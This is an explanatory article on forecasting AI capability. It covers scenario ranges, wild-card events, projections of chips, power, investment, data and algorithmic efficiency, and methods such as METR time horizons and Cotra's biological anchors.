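# Scenario ranges and wild-card events in long-run forecasts of AI capability

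## What a bounded forecast is and what counts as a wild card

A bounded forecast gives a lower and an upper limit for some quantity at a stated date, on stated assumptions. The form suits AI capability because some of its drivers, such as chip production, electricity supply and investment, change slowly enough for forecasters to project them years ahead. Forecasters use the term "wild card" for an event that they can't project in this way and that could move progress outside the range, such as a war that halts chip production or AI systems taking over much of the work of developing their successors. Both ideas come from military and corporate planning after the Second World War.

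### One forecast in three forms

Take a question of the kind AI forecasters ask: when will an AI system first succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person a month? One forecaster might answer "January 2029". Another might put an 80% chance on some date between May 2028 and January 2031. Someone else might decline to give either, and describe instead a world where investment in AI keeps growing, a world where it dries up and a world where AI does most AI research, with a rough date for each. (The dates are invented, but the end of this section shows how a forecaster could arrive at them.)

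A forecast that gives a single date is almost sure to be wrong, and readers cannot tell whether to expect a miss of a month or of ten years. Forecasts given as 80% intervals can be checked over many cases, because about four in five of the intervals should contain the outcome, but one miss proves little. A forecaster who offers scenarios promises less, only that each scenario is internally consistent and that the set covers the differences that matter. If the scenarios carry no probabilities, hardly any outcome can refute them.

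A bounded forecast gives numerical limits, as an interval does, and names the conditions under which they hold, as scenarios do. "Between May 2028 and January 2031, provided that nothing interrupts the supply of chips" is false if chips keep flowing and the date falls outside the range. It doesn't apply if a blockade cuts off the supply. This is a sensible way to divide up the problem, but a forecaster can abuse it by attaching so many conditions that the forecast can never be wrong.

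### Where the method came from

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute used all three forms in a single paper, *Toward the Year 2000* (1967). They started from an American gross national product of about $692 billion in 1965 and gave a range for 2000 of under $1,500 billion to nearly $4,000 billion in constant dollars, equivalent to average growth of 2.2% to 5.1% a year. Their best estimate was near the top of the range. They also sketched a "Standard World" and eight variations on it, some more integrated, some more inward-looking and some in greater disarray. American output roughly tripled, which was within the range but well below their best estimate. They attached no probability to the range, so nobody can say whether it was too wide.

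The Standard World rested on what they called a "surprise-free" projection, one that "seems less surprising than any other specific possibility". They listed thirteen long-running tendencies of Western society, among them urbanization, economic growth and the accumulation of scientific knowledge, and assumed that these would continue. They then projected variables such as population and national product in line with those tendencies and with what theory led them to expect. A naive extrapolation, which simply extends a line through past data, gave a world population of 7.2 billion in 2000, while the surprise-free figure was 6.4 billion. The actual number was a little over 6 billion.

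The projection left out invasion, revolution, famine, depression, cheap doomsday weapons and new mass movements, but Kahn and Wiener wrote that it would be very surprising if any period of thirty-three years passed without many political and technological surprises. A path can be likelier than any other specific path and still be unlikely, because there are so many others. Their Standard World for 2000 included a Soviet Union of 350 million people and an East Germany, but neither state lasted that long. A surprise-free projection is useful mainly as a baseline for measuring departures.

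According to Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, Kahn had no use for probabilities in scenarios and understood a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events leading out of the present. Two corporate planners who came to Kahn for advice, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Royal Dutch/Shell, changed the meaning to a description of an alternative future state. In *Scenarios*, an account of the Shell work, Wack (1985) separated predetermined elements from critical uncertainties. Predetermined elements are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, and whose consequences have yet to unfold. Wack's example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain can forecast that the floodwater will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. A critical uncertainty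 is a factor that matters greatly to the outcome and whose course nobody knows. Wack thought that every future contains some predetermined elements, but seldom enough to justify a single-line forecast.

Shell's planners studied the position of the oil-producing countries to identify what was already determined about future oil prices. They worked out that Iran's reserves would grow for about five years and then shrink, after which Iran would gain more from higher prices than from higher output. Saudi Arabia could pump far more, but it would then earn more than its government could usefully spend. No exporter had both ample reserves and ample use for the income. By 1973 the planners treated a steep rise in the oil price as predetermined, but its date, size and the reactions to it remained open. They had tentatively dated the disruption to 1975, and it came in the autumn of 1973. An event can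 therefore be predetermined while its date remains a critical uncertainty, a combination that recurs in forecasts of AI.

Wack's team used the same reasoning to rule futures out. For oil supply to meet the demand that the industry expected for 1985, exploration had to succeed in every oil province at once. Shell's staff gave each province about a 30% chance. If the chances are independent, the probability of success in just three provinces is below 3%. Producers also had to be willing to run down their reserves to suit consumers, and no crisis could require spare capacity. The planners called this combination the "three-miracles" scenario.

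The Shell story has made scenario planning look good ever since, but it calls for some caution because Wack led the work and told the story twelve years after the event. By the same account, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. Wack's criticism of ordinary ranges holds up without the success story. Wack complained that most scenarios only put numbers on an obvious uncertainty, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel, and give no reason why the limits lie there. Wack reproduces one large oil company's 1978 forecast range for world oil demand, and by 1984 actual demand was far outside it.

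Most people now associate scenario work with a cone that is narrow at the present and widens with every year. Taylor (1988), in *Alternative World Scenarios for Strategic Planning*, called it the "cone of plausibility" and credited the idea to two US Army officers, Stephen Rutz and Robert McEldowney, who needed it around November 1986 to plan where to station troops in 2020. Taylor's four scenarios run from the present through cross-sections of the cone at 2005 and 2020. Each must follow from the present by cause and effect, and planners check it by tracing it backwards. The futurist Joseph Voros (The Voroscope, 2017) found that Taylor's cone predates Hancock and Bezold's 1994 version, which drew on a 1978 division of futures into possible, plausible, probable and preferable.

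When a quantity grows exponentially, the widening can be calculated. If two forecasters agree on today's value but one expects it to triple each year and the other expects it to quintuple, their figures will differ by a factor of 1.7 after one year and almost 13 after five. Taylor's cone had no such numbers. Taylor warned that drawing it did not make a forecast more accurate, and the four scenarios deliberately included no best case, worst case, or upper or lower limit. The edge of the cone is a judgement about what seems plausible, which a bounded forecast has to replace with figures and reasons.

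### What counts as a wild card

Taylor defined "wild cards" as futures outside the cone, involving disruptive, catastrophic or anomalous events that planners could not foresee. The drawing of the cone shows four: a major war, a major natural disaster, a worldwide depression and the USSR becoming a democracy. The report appeared in January 1988, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. An event's place outside the cone reflects what planners believe when they draw the cone. If a wild card occurs, Taylor wrote, planners suspend the scenarios until they can find a new baseline.

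The usual definition of a wild card is a future development or event with a relatively low probability and a likely high impact. It dates from a 1992 report by the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, the French consultancy BIPE Conseil and the Institute for the Future in California. John Petersen of the Arlington Institute, an American futures group, made the term popular with the book *Out of the Blue*. In an adaptation of the book, *Wild Cards* (2001), Petersen adds that the event must be global in scope, directly affect human life, be potentially disruptive for good or ill, be beyond the control of any single institution, group or person, and move fast. Speed matters most, so Petersen counts the crash of 1929 and the depression that followed, but not the entry of large numbers of women into paid employment in the 1950s, which surprised people and had great effects but came slowly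 enough for society to adjust.

Petersen's list fits AI forecasting poorly in one respect. A single institution could control an event that makes a forecast badly wrong, such as a government banning the training of large models or a laboratory discovering a far cheaper training method. The 1992 definition works better here: a wild card is an event that forecasters judge unlikely within the forecast period and that would have a large effect if it happened. Whether an event qualifies therefore depends partly on the length of the period. A severe earthquake in a chip-making region may be unlikely in the next three years and quite likely in the next fifty.

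Writers often do not distinguish wild cards from related ideas. The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios* (2026), published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, uses "wildcard", "black swan" and "long tail" as names for the same events. This does little harm in general advice to planners, but anyone setting a forecast's upper limit needs to distinguish these ideas.

The tail of a probability distribution is the set of extreme results that a model already allows. An 80% interval usually leaves a 10% chance of a result below it and a 10% chance of one above it. Those results come from the same equations as the ones in the middle, but with unusually high or low inputs. A wild card is an event that changes the equations or stops them from applying. If a model assumes that computing power grows by a factor of three to five each year, growth by a factor of 2.8 is a tail outcome. A blockade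 that cuts off the chips is a wild card, and widening the interval a little does not account for it. Both can lead to the same number, so you can't always tell from the result which one occurred. A forecaster can include a wild card in the calculation by giving it a probability or by issuing a conditional forecast, which holds only if the event does or does not happen.

A black swan, in the strict sense, is an event that nobody had thought of. Hauptman and Steinmüller (2018) point out that by definition nobody can analyse real unknown unknowns in advance. So no list of wild cards can contain a black swan, because someone has already thought of every event on the list. Forecasters can lengthen the list with methods such as expert surveys and searches for weak signals (early, incomplete evidence that an event may be coming). They can only leave a margin for the events they still miss, and they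 have no way to calculate how large it should be.

Wild cards differ from visible trends that people ignored. The 1973 oil shock surprised most of the industry, although Shell's planners had been looking at its causes for years. Calling it a wild card would excuse a failure of observation. The distinction is hard to draw in practice. Petersen's own examples of developments that could trigger a wild card include growing water scarcity and a narrowing gap between humans and machines, both of which sound like trends.

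*Wild Cards in Natural Resource Planning* (2023), a US Forest Service paper, observes that specific wild cards are improbable but that wild cards in general occur more often than people realize, and cites the 2008 financial crisis. For example, if ten independent events each have a 5% chance of happening within a decade, the chance that at least one happens is about 40%. Independence is a strong assumption, however, since the paper describes how one wild card can set off others.

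### Two measures of AI progress

A bounded forecast sets limits on a quantity. Forecasts of AI commonly use effective compute, which describes what goes into a system, and time horizon, which describes what the system can do.

Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose a developer trains one model with 10^25 arithmetic operations and, two years later, another with 10^26. In the meantime, researchers improve the algorithms so that a given result takes a third as much computing power. Computing power has grown tenfold and efficiency threefold, so effective compute has grown thirtyfold. The second model performs as if the developer had trained it with the old algorithms and 3 × 10^26 operations. The efficiency figure depends on which result researchers use to measure it, so effective compute is a less exact measure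 than a count of chips.

Growth of this kind is easier to compare as a doubling time, which is the elapsed time multiplied by ln 2 and divided by the natural logarithm of the growth factor. Thirtyfold growth in 24 months gives a doubling time of 24 × 0.693 / 3.40, or just under five months.

Time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Evaluators time people on a collection of tasks, run the AI system on the same tasks, and fit a curve of its success rate against task length. A system that succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks and 50% of ten-hour tasks has an 80% time horizon of two hours and a 50% time horizon of ten hours, though the system itself may finish the tasks in minutes. The gap between the two horizons matters to anyone who wants to rely on the work, because the system fails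 half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon.

The dates at the start of this section follow from such a system. If its 50% horizon is ten hours in January 2027, the horizon has to double four times to reach a working month of about 160 hours. With a doubling time of six months, that takes two years and gives January 2029. Doubling every four months gives May 2028, and doubling every twelve months gives January 2031. A forecaster who is 80% confident that the doubling time is constant and lies between four and twelve months can therefore give May 2028 to January 2031 as an 80% interval. If a blockade froze all progress for two years, the slowest case would move to January 2033, which no steady doubling time in that range can produce.

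## The inputs to AI progress that can be projected years ahead

Long construction times limit how much of an input to AI progress can be available in a given year. If a transmission line takes ten years to build and nobody has begun it, no data center will draw power from it in 2030. Long contracts keep spending from falling, because a company with a fifteen-year lease owes the rent whether or not customers come. An input stays predetermined for about as long as these lead times and contracts last, which varies a great deal from one input to another. Even then, no input is as certain as Wack's flood on the Ganges, since a company can abandon a half-built data center.

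The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three inputs to AI progress: computing power, algorithms and data. Developers have increased the computing power behind their largest training runs about fivefold a year, and whether they can continue depends mostly on chip factories, power lines and budgets.

### The 2024 study of limits to 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the inputs to AI, published *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, an early attempt to quantify the limits on scaling. The group asked whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year, its estimate of the trend at the time. The largest runs then used about 5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. Six more years of fourfold growth would multiply that by 4^6, or 4,096, to about 2 × 10^29, about 10,000 times the size of the run that produced OpenAI's GPT-4.

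The power calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had just trained with 4 × 10^25 operations on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and supporting hardware, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as many operations. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by then, lower-precision arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power requirement by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need roughly 200 times as much power as Meta's cluster, or between 5 and 6 gigawatts.

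On the supply side, US data centers had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts, which would reach about 90 by 2030 if it grew 15% a year. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company held a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would get about 8 gigawatts. That is only slightly more than enough, and other plausible growth rates and shares give 2 to 45 gigawatts.

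A run of 2 × 10^29 operations also needs almost 20 million H100s. The world would need about 100 million for one laboratory to obtain that many with a fifth of the supply. Epoch AI based its projection of chip production on the two manufacturing steps that were limiting it, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a single unit. It assumed that production would grow by 30% to 100% a year, and its middle estimate would allow a run of 9 × 10^29 operations.

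For data, the study used the "Chinchilla" rule, which recommends about 20 tokens (word fragments) of training text for each parameter of the model. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with D/20 parameters trained on D tokens needs 6 × D × D/20, or 0.3 × D², operations. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^28 operations, somewhat short of the target. Images and video could make up the difference, but nobody knew how much text a picture replaces, and Epoch AI's estimates ran from 2 to 290 tokens per image.

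The fourth limit is latency, since some work has to happen in sequence. Each batch of data passes through the model's layers in order, and each batch has to wait for the previous one. A nine-month run can therefore complete only a limited number of steps, and bigger batches help only up to a point.

| Limit | Largest training run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
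| Chips | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

The lowest ceiling limits the size of a training run, and Epoch AI's combined estimate was 2 × 10^29, which is on the trend. Taking the lowest of several uncertain ceilings reduces the estimate, because every input has to suffice at once, as in Shell's "three-miracles" scenario. The reduction is smaller because Epoch AI assumed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in data center power and growth in chip output, reasoning that people who invest heavily in one will invest in the other.

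The study left open whether anyone would pay for such a run, which would need a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Its result was therefore a limit on what developers could do by 2030 if they wanted to.

### Chips

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new, the annual growth was about sixfold. The slower rate is within the range of 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold implied by the 2024 study, which assumed 30% to 100% more chips each year and 44% more computing power per chip. A forecast that extended the 2023 growth rate would have been far too high.

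Growth may be slowing, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the quarter that ended in July. Single quarters are too noisy to show whether growth is slowing. For example, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

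Chip output is predictable because packaging plants need complex equipment from many suppliers and specially trained staff. In 2024 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, planned to expand its packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026, and memory makers had sold nearly all their output until 2026. Packaging and memory, rather than processor dies, limited the production of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Outsiders could therefore project output about two years ahead. From late 2026, they could project output to late 2028, after which it depends more and more on decisions that companies have yet to make. These projections assume that no war or embargo interrupts the supply.

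By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. The total computing power of the world's AI chips has lately grown about 2.6-fold a year, and at that rate it will pass 100 million H100 equivalents in the autumn of 2027. Chips are therefore a weaker constraint on a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP than they seemed in 2024, though such a run won't necessarily happen in 2027, because developers also need chips to serve customers and run experiments.

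### Electrical power and building sites

Lead times for power vary more than those for chips. Epoch AI found that developers could build a gas or solar plant in under two years, while the most recent US power stations above 3 gigawatts took around five. Transformers took up to two years to arrive. New generating plants waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and transmission lines took about ten. If the queue stays that long, a plant that joins it in December 2026 will connect around the end of 2031. Most of the power the grid can deliver to data centers before 2030 is therefore already planned. Companies can avoid the queue by generating power on site, so grid delays limit them less than these figures suggest. Epoch AI thought that a developer willing to pay for new power stations could get much more electricity with three to five years' notice.

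Demand for power has risen faster than the 2024 study projected. Its middle estimate was 30 gigawatts for all AI data centers in the United States in 2030. By July 2026 AI was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. OpenAI alone went from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026. That is about what the 2024 study estimated one training run would need in 2030, though each company spreads its power over many sites and uses.

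Forecasts are most concrete for individual construction sites, because analysts can track the buildings as they go up. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months. Epoch AI calculates that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest operating site is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s according to Epoch AI's schedule. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of data centers by power listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, just below the 2024 study's likely range of 1 to 5 gigawatts for a single campus by 2030.

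On the schedule, the record should pass to Goodnight, a Google site, with 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027, then to a site at Cedar Rapids with 3.5 million in November, and then to Meta's Hyperion with 3.7 million in January 2028. From Colossus 2 to Hyperion, the record would grow 3.4-fold in eighteen months, doubling about every ten months instead of every seven. Either the pace is slowing or some developer will build a large site faster than these. The schedule lists almost no sites after early 2028, so this driver stops being predetermined then, and delays could make that happen sooner.

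Local opposition matters most for the sites that would fill the gap. On 3 November 2026, US voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, and voted against the data centers in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). A company can often move a project to another town, but it then has to restart the permit and grid connection processes. Votes like these are more likely to delay sites due in 2029 than to stop buildings already under construction.

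### Investment

Spending is committed under longer contracts than any other driver, but its growth rate is among the least certain. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had put $1.1 trillion into capital spending since 2023 and planned another $745 billion for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026). The big cloud companies have been raising this spending by about 70% a year. Epoch AI adds that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the same growth in spending buys roughly 1.7 × 1.3 = 2.2 times as much new computing capacity every year, close to the measured 2.5.

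By the end of October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, relays the count from Bloomberg and divides it into $1.3 trillion of future leases and $1.9 trillion of other orders. The total is easy to misread because some leases run for 30 years, each company reports its figures differently, and part of the money, such as Amazon's content deals, has nothing to do with data centers. For example, CNA's *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech*, a Reuters report from August 2026, lists $260 billion of Oracle leases that start between the company's fiscal years 2027 and 2029 and generally run for 15 to 19 years. Spread evenly, that comes to $14 to $17 billion a year.

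Oracle will owe those payments into the 2040s, which sets a minimum level of spending for as long as the company can pay. But the trend in training runs depends on growth in spending, which is hard to predict from a minimum level. The five companies' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so further increases depend on lenders and shareholders, who can change their minds quickly.

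Even with unlimited financing, a developer can grow its computing power faster than the world's stock only by taking a larger share of it, and that share cannot exceed 100%. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, and the world's stock about threefold. In Epoch AI's illustration, two leading developers together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and grow a third faster than the total. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If the five largest developers all grow that fast, their combined share reaches 100% around the middle of 2028, because they already had just under half at the end of 2025.

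After that, their growth has to fall to the world's rate unless spending accelerates. Continued fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year. If spending is perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, even doubling it each year would bring it to $4 trillion in 2029, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI is by then dramatically speeding up the whole economy. The 2024 study treated fourfold growth to 2030 as physically possible, but on the 2026 figures it looks hard to finance after about 2028. A forecaster would do better to assume that the growth of training runs will slow towards that of chip output.

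### Training data

Text is in one sense the most predetermined input, because people have already written most of what developers could use by 2030. In 2024 the largest known training sets held about 15 trillion tokens, roughly a thirtieth of the indexed web, and Epoch AI expected the web to grow only 50% by 2030. Under the Chinchilla rule, data has to double whenever computing power quadruples. If computing power grows fourfold a year, developers would need 30 times as much text after about five years, so the supply would run out around 2029.

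That date is uncertain because developers can also generate data. Epoch AI described a method in which a model writes training text by reasoning step by step. This uses ten times as much computing power per answer, and the answers are about as good as those of a model trained with ten times as much computing power. A developer can then train the larger model on them. Generating the data takes about as much computing power as the training itself, so the total doubles. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI left it out of its ceiling because the evidence elsewhere was mixed. If the method works widely, developers can get past the data limit by using more computing power.

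Developers also buy data produced by people. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) puts the annual revenue of two labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each, most of it apparently from large AI laboratories, and guesses that this spending grows three- to fourfold a year. It argues that much of the progress researchers credit to better algorithms comes from better data. If so, part of algorithmic progress, the next driver, depends on budgets and is a little easier to project than it seems.

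### Algorithmic efficiency

A better training method requires no construction, so a laboratory that finds one can use it in its next run. No public schedule shows how many such discoveries to expect in 2028. Forecasters have only the past rate of improvement to go on, and researchers disagree about that rate.

The usual starting point is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. Their method builds on a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's prediction error L to its number of parameters N and its training tokens D:

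L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar year, even when the real ones stay the same. If a 2020 model predicts as well as a 2016 model but has fewer parameters and was trained on less text, they attribute the difference to algorithms. The doubling time for effective compute is then 1/(1/T_N + 1/T_D), where T_N and T_D are the doubling times for effective parameters and effective data.

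"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It excludes later fine-tuning and methods that let a model reason at length before answering.

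Later estimates vary more widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* is at the low end, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end. *The Price of Progress* (2025) falls between them, as does a figure that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes from newer work by Ho and others.

| Estimate | What it tracks | Gain per year | Halving time |
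|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training, with data and model size held fixed | 1.6× | 18 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 8 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of running open models, less the fall in hardware prices | 3× | 7½ months |
| Newer work cited in *From AGI to ASI* | Recent models | 6× | 5 months |
| MIRI | Least training compute that reaches a given test score | 60× | 2 months |

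The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure describes how fast a developer can catch up with a level that others have already reached, which is easier than reaching it first. Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, but one concerns pre-training, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third is based on the price of using finished models, so they hardly confirm one another.

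Researchers also disagree more fundamentally about whether efficiency rises by itself. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce in experiments the historical gains, which Ho's group had estimated at about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. They trained small models and removed well-known improvements one at a time. Multiplying the separate effects implied a 21.7-fold gain, but the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold.

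They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The transformer reached an easy target with about 8 times less computing power and a harder one with 29 times less, and its advantage grew with the size of the run. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. Two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale: the move to transformers and the adoption of the Chinchilla rule. Both bring larger gains at larger scale. On this account, much of the apparent progress came from developers spending more on methods they already had. The rate of progress also depends on the starting point, since the same history can show exponential progress when measured against an LSTM and none when measured against a transformer.

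Whether efficiency improves with time or with scale makes a large difference to forecasts once growth in computing power slows. Suppose computing power has grown fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, and growth in computing power then drops to twofold. If efficiency improves with time alone, effective compute still grows 2 × 3 = 6-fold a year. If efficiency depends entirely on scale, its growth drops to the square root of three, or about 1.7-fold, because twofold growth is half as much as fourfold on a logarithmic scale. Effective compute then grows only 3.5-fold a year. After five years, the first forecast is almost 16 times higher than the second. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies growth in hardware, investment and efficiency to get about tenfold a year. This describes recent years fairly well, but it would overstate growth in a slowdown if Gundlach and colleagues are right.

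Their evidence is limited because the largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, while the conclusion concerns models thousands of times larger. The older data are also inconclusive. Ho and colleagues tested about 90 versions of their equation, and those that allowed for different or changing scaling exponents predicted the held-out results nearly as well as the preferred version. The truth is probably a mixture, since researchers do find new methods, and many of those methods show their benefits only in large runs.

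Forecasters need a much wider range for algorithms than for hardware. If chip capacity grows 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year, the high estimate is about five times the low one after four years. For efficiency gains of 1.6-fold to 6-fold a year, a range that excludes MIRI's figure, the high estimate is about 200 times the low one. Efficiency progress is also the largest source of uncertainty in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which models AI systems that do AI research. Knowing its rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether that research accelerates without more chips or people, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

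## How projected inputs are turned into a range of capabilities

Forecasters who know how fast computing power will grow still need a rule for converting that growth into capability. Most of the uncertainty in a long-run forecast comes from this step, because forecasters can't get the rule from construction schedules or order books. The rules in use range from a simple proportion to simulations in which AI systems do the research that improves them.

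### Horizon growth in proportion to computing power

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the 50% time horizon of leading systems on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Computing power also grew at a steady rate in those years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that the growth in computing power drives the growth in the horizon, and derive a simple rule:

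future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

Growth here is measured on a logarithmic scale, in doublings per year. If computing power has grown fourfold a year (two doublings) and the horizon has doubled every seven months (1.71 doublings a year), each doubling of computing power has come with 0.86 doublings of the horizon. At that ratio, if computing power then grows only twofold a year, the horizon will double every 14 months.

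The system in the earlier example has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours in January 2027. At the old pace, its 50% horizon needs four doublings, or 28 months, to reach a working month, which gives May 2029. If this slowdown begins in January 2028, the first year brings 1.7 doublings and the other 2.3 take 32 months, which gives September 2030. The 80% horizon needs 6.3 doublings, so its date moves from September 2030 to May 2033. The delay is 16 months for the 50% horizon and 32 months for the 80% horizon, because more of the 80% horizon's doublings fall in the slow period.

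The rule rests on two equations. One makes the time horizon a function of effective compute, and the other makes progress in algorithms depend on the computing power that developers use for experiments. When that computing power grows steadily, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at a fixed proportion of the growth rate of computing power. A slowdown in computing power therefore slows the horizon's growth in two ways, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments. In the estimates that Whitfill and colleagues use, one doubling of training compute gives 0.45 doublings of the horizon, and efficiency grows 0.95 times as fast as experimental compute, so each doubling of all research computing power gives 0.45 × 1.95, or about 0.89, doublings of the horizon. This is close to the 0.86 in the example.

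The most debatable assumption is that computing power, not the supply of researchers, limits research on algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which OpenAI's staff matters and grows 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving the growth of computing power cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so human researchers make little difference to the result. AI systems that do research might make a much larger difference, since their number could grow far faster.

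The rule also needs the past ratio to be stable. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post from February 2026, notes that the trend in time horizons steepened around 2024, when developers began to let models reason at length before answering. A new technique can evidently change the ratio, and the rule cannot predict the next such technique.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the rule on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in size. Within a family, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. They inferred most of the horizons from scores on other tests. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and test. Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the ratio of text to parameters, and therefore the efficiency of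 training, varied with size. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%. The fit is good, but it comes from only two families, and the line flattens somewhat at the top.

The forecast bases future computing power on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In those projections, OpenAI's computing power stays near its historical trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. As a result, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the trend implies. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by two years, or by seven if the flattening among the largest models is real, so the straight-line version probably understates the effect of a slowdown. OpenAI can revise its projections, however, and higher spending would shorten the delays.

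### Models that set a compute requirement

Earlier forecasters had no time-horizon data to extrapolate, so they estimated how much computing power a milestone would need and when a developer could afford it. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) did this at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, for a "transformative model", one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimated in six ways how much computation it would take to train something comparable using the algorithms of 2020. The table combines Cotra's weights with the medians in a later summary by Epoch AI.

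| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Brain-sized model, feedback within minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Brain-sized model, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
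| Long-horizon network | Brain-sized model, feedback over weeks to decades | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

The evolution anchor shows how rough the estimates are. Cotra assumed that 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, each with a nematode worm's brain performing 10^4 operations a second. That is 10^25 operations a second, or 10^41 over the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons. The three network anchors differ in "effective horizon length", the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made a model better or worse. This is different from the time horizon that METR measures. Cotra considered effective horizon length the largest source of uncertainty and allowed values from one second to about 32 years.

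Some of these distributions assigned sizeable probability to amounts of computation that companies could already afford. Cotra reasoned that if so little were enough, somebody would have built the model or at least profited from coming close. The report therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 operations, the size of the largest training run of 2019, and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability.

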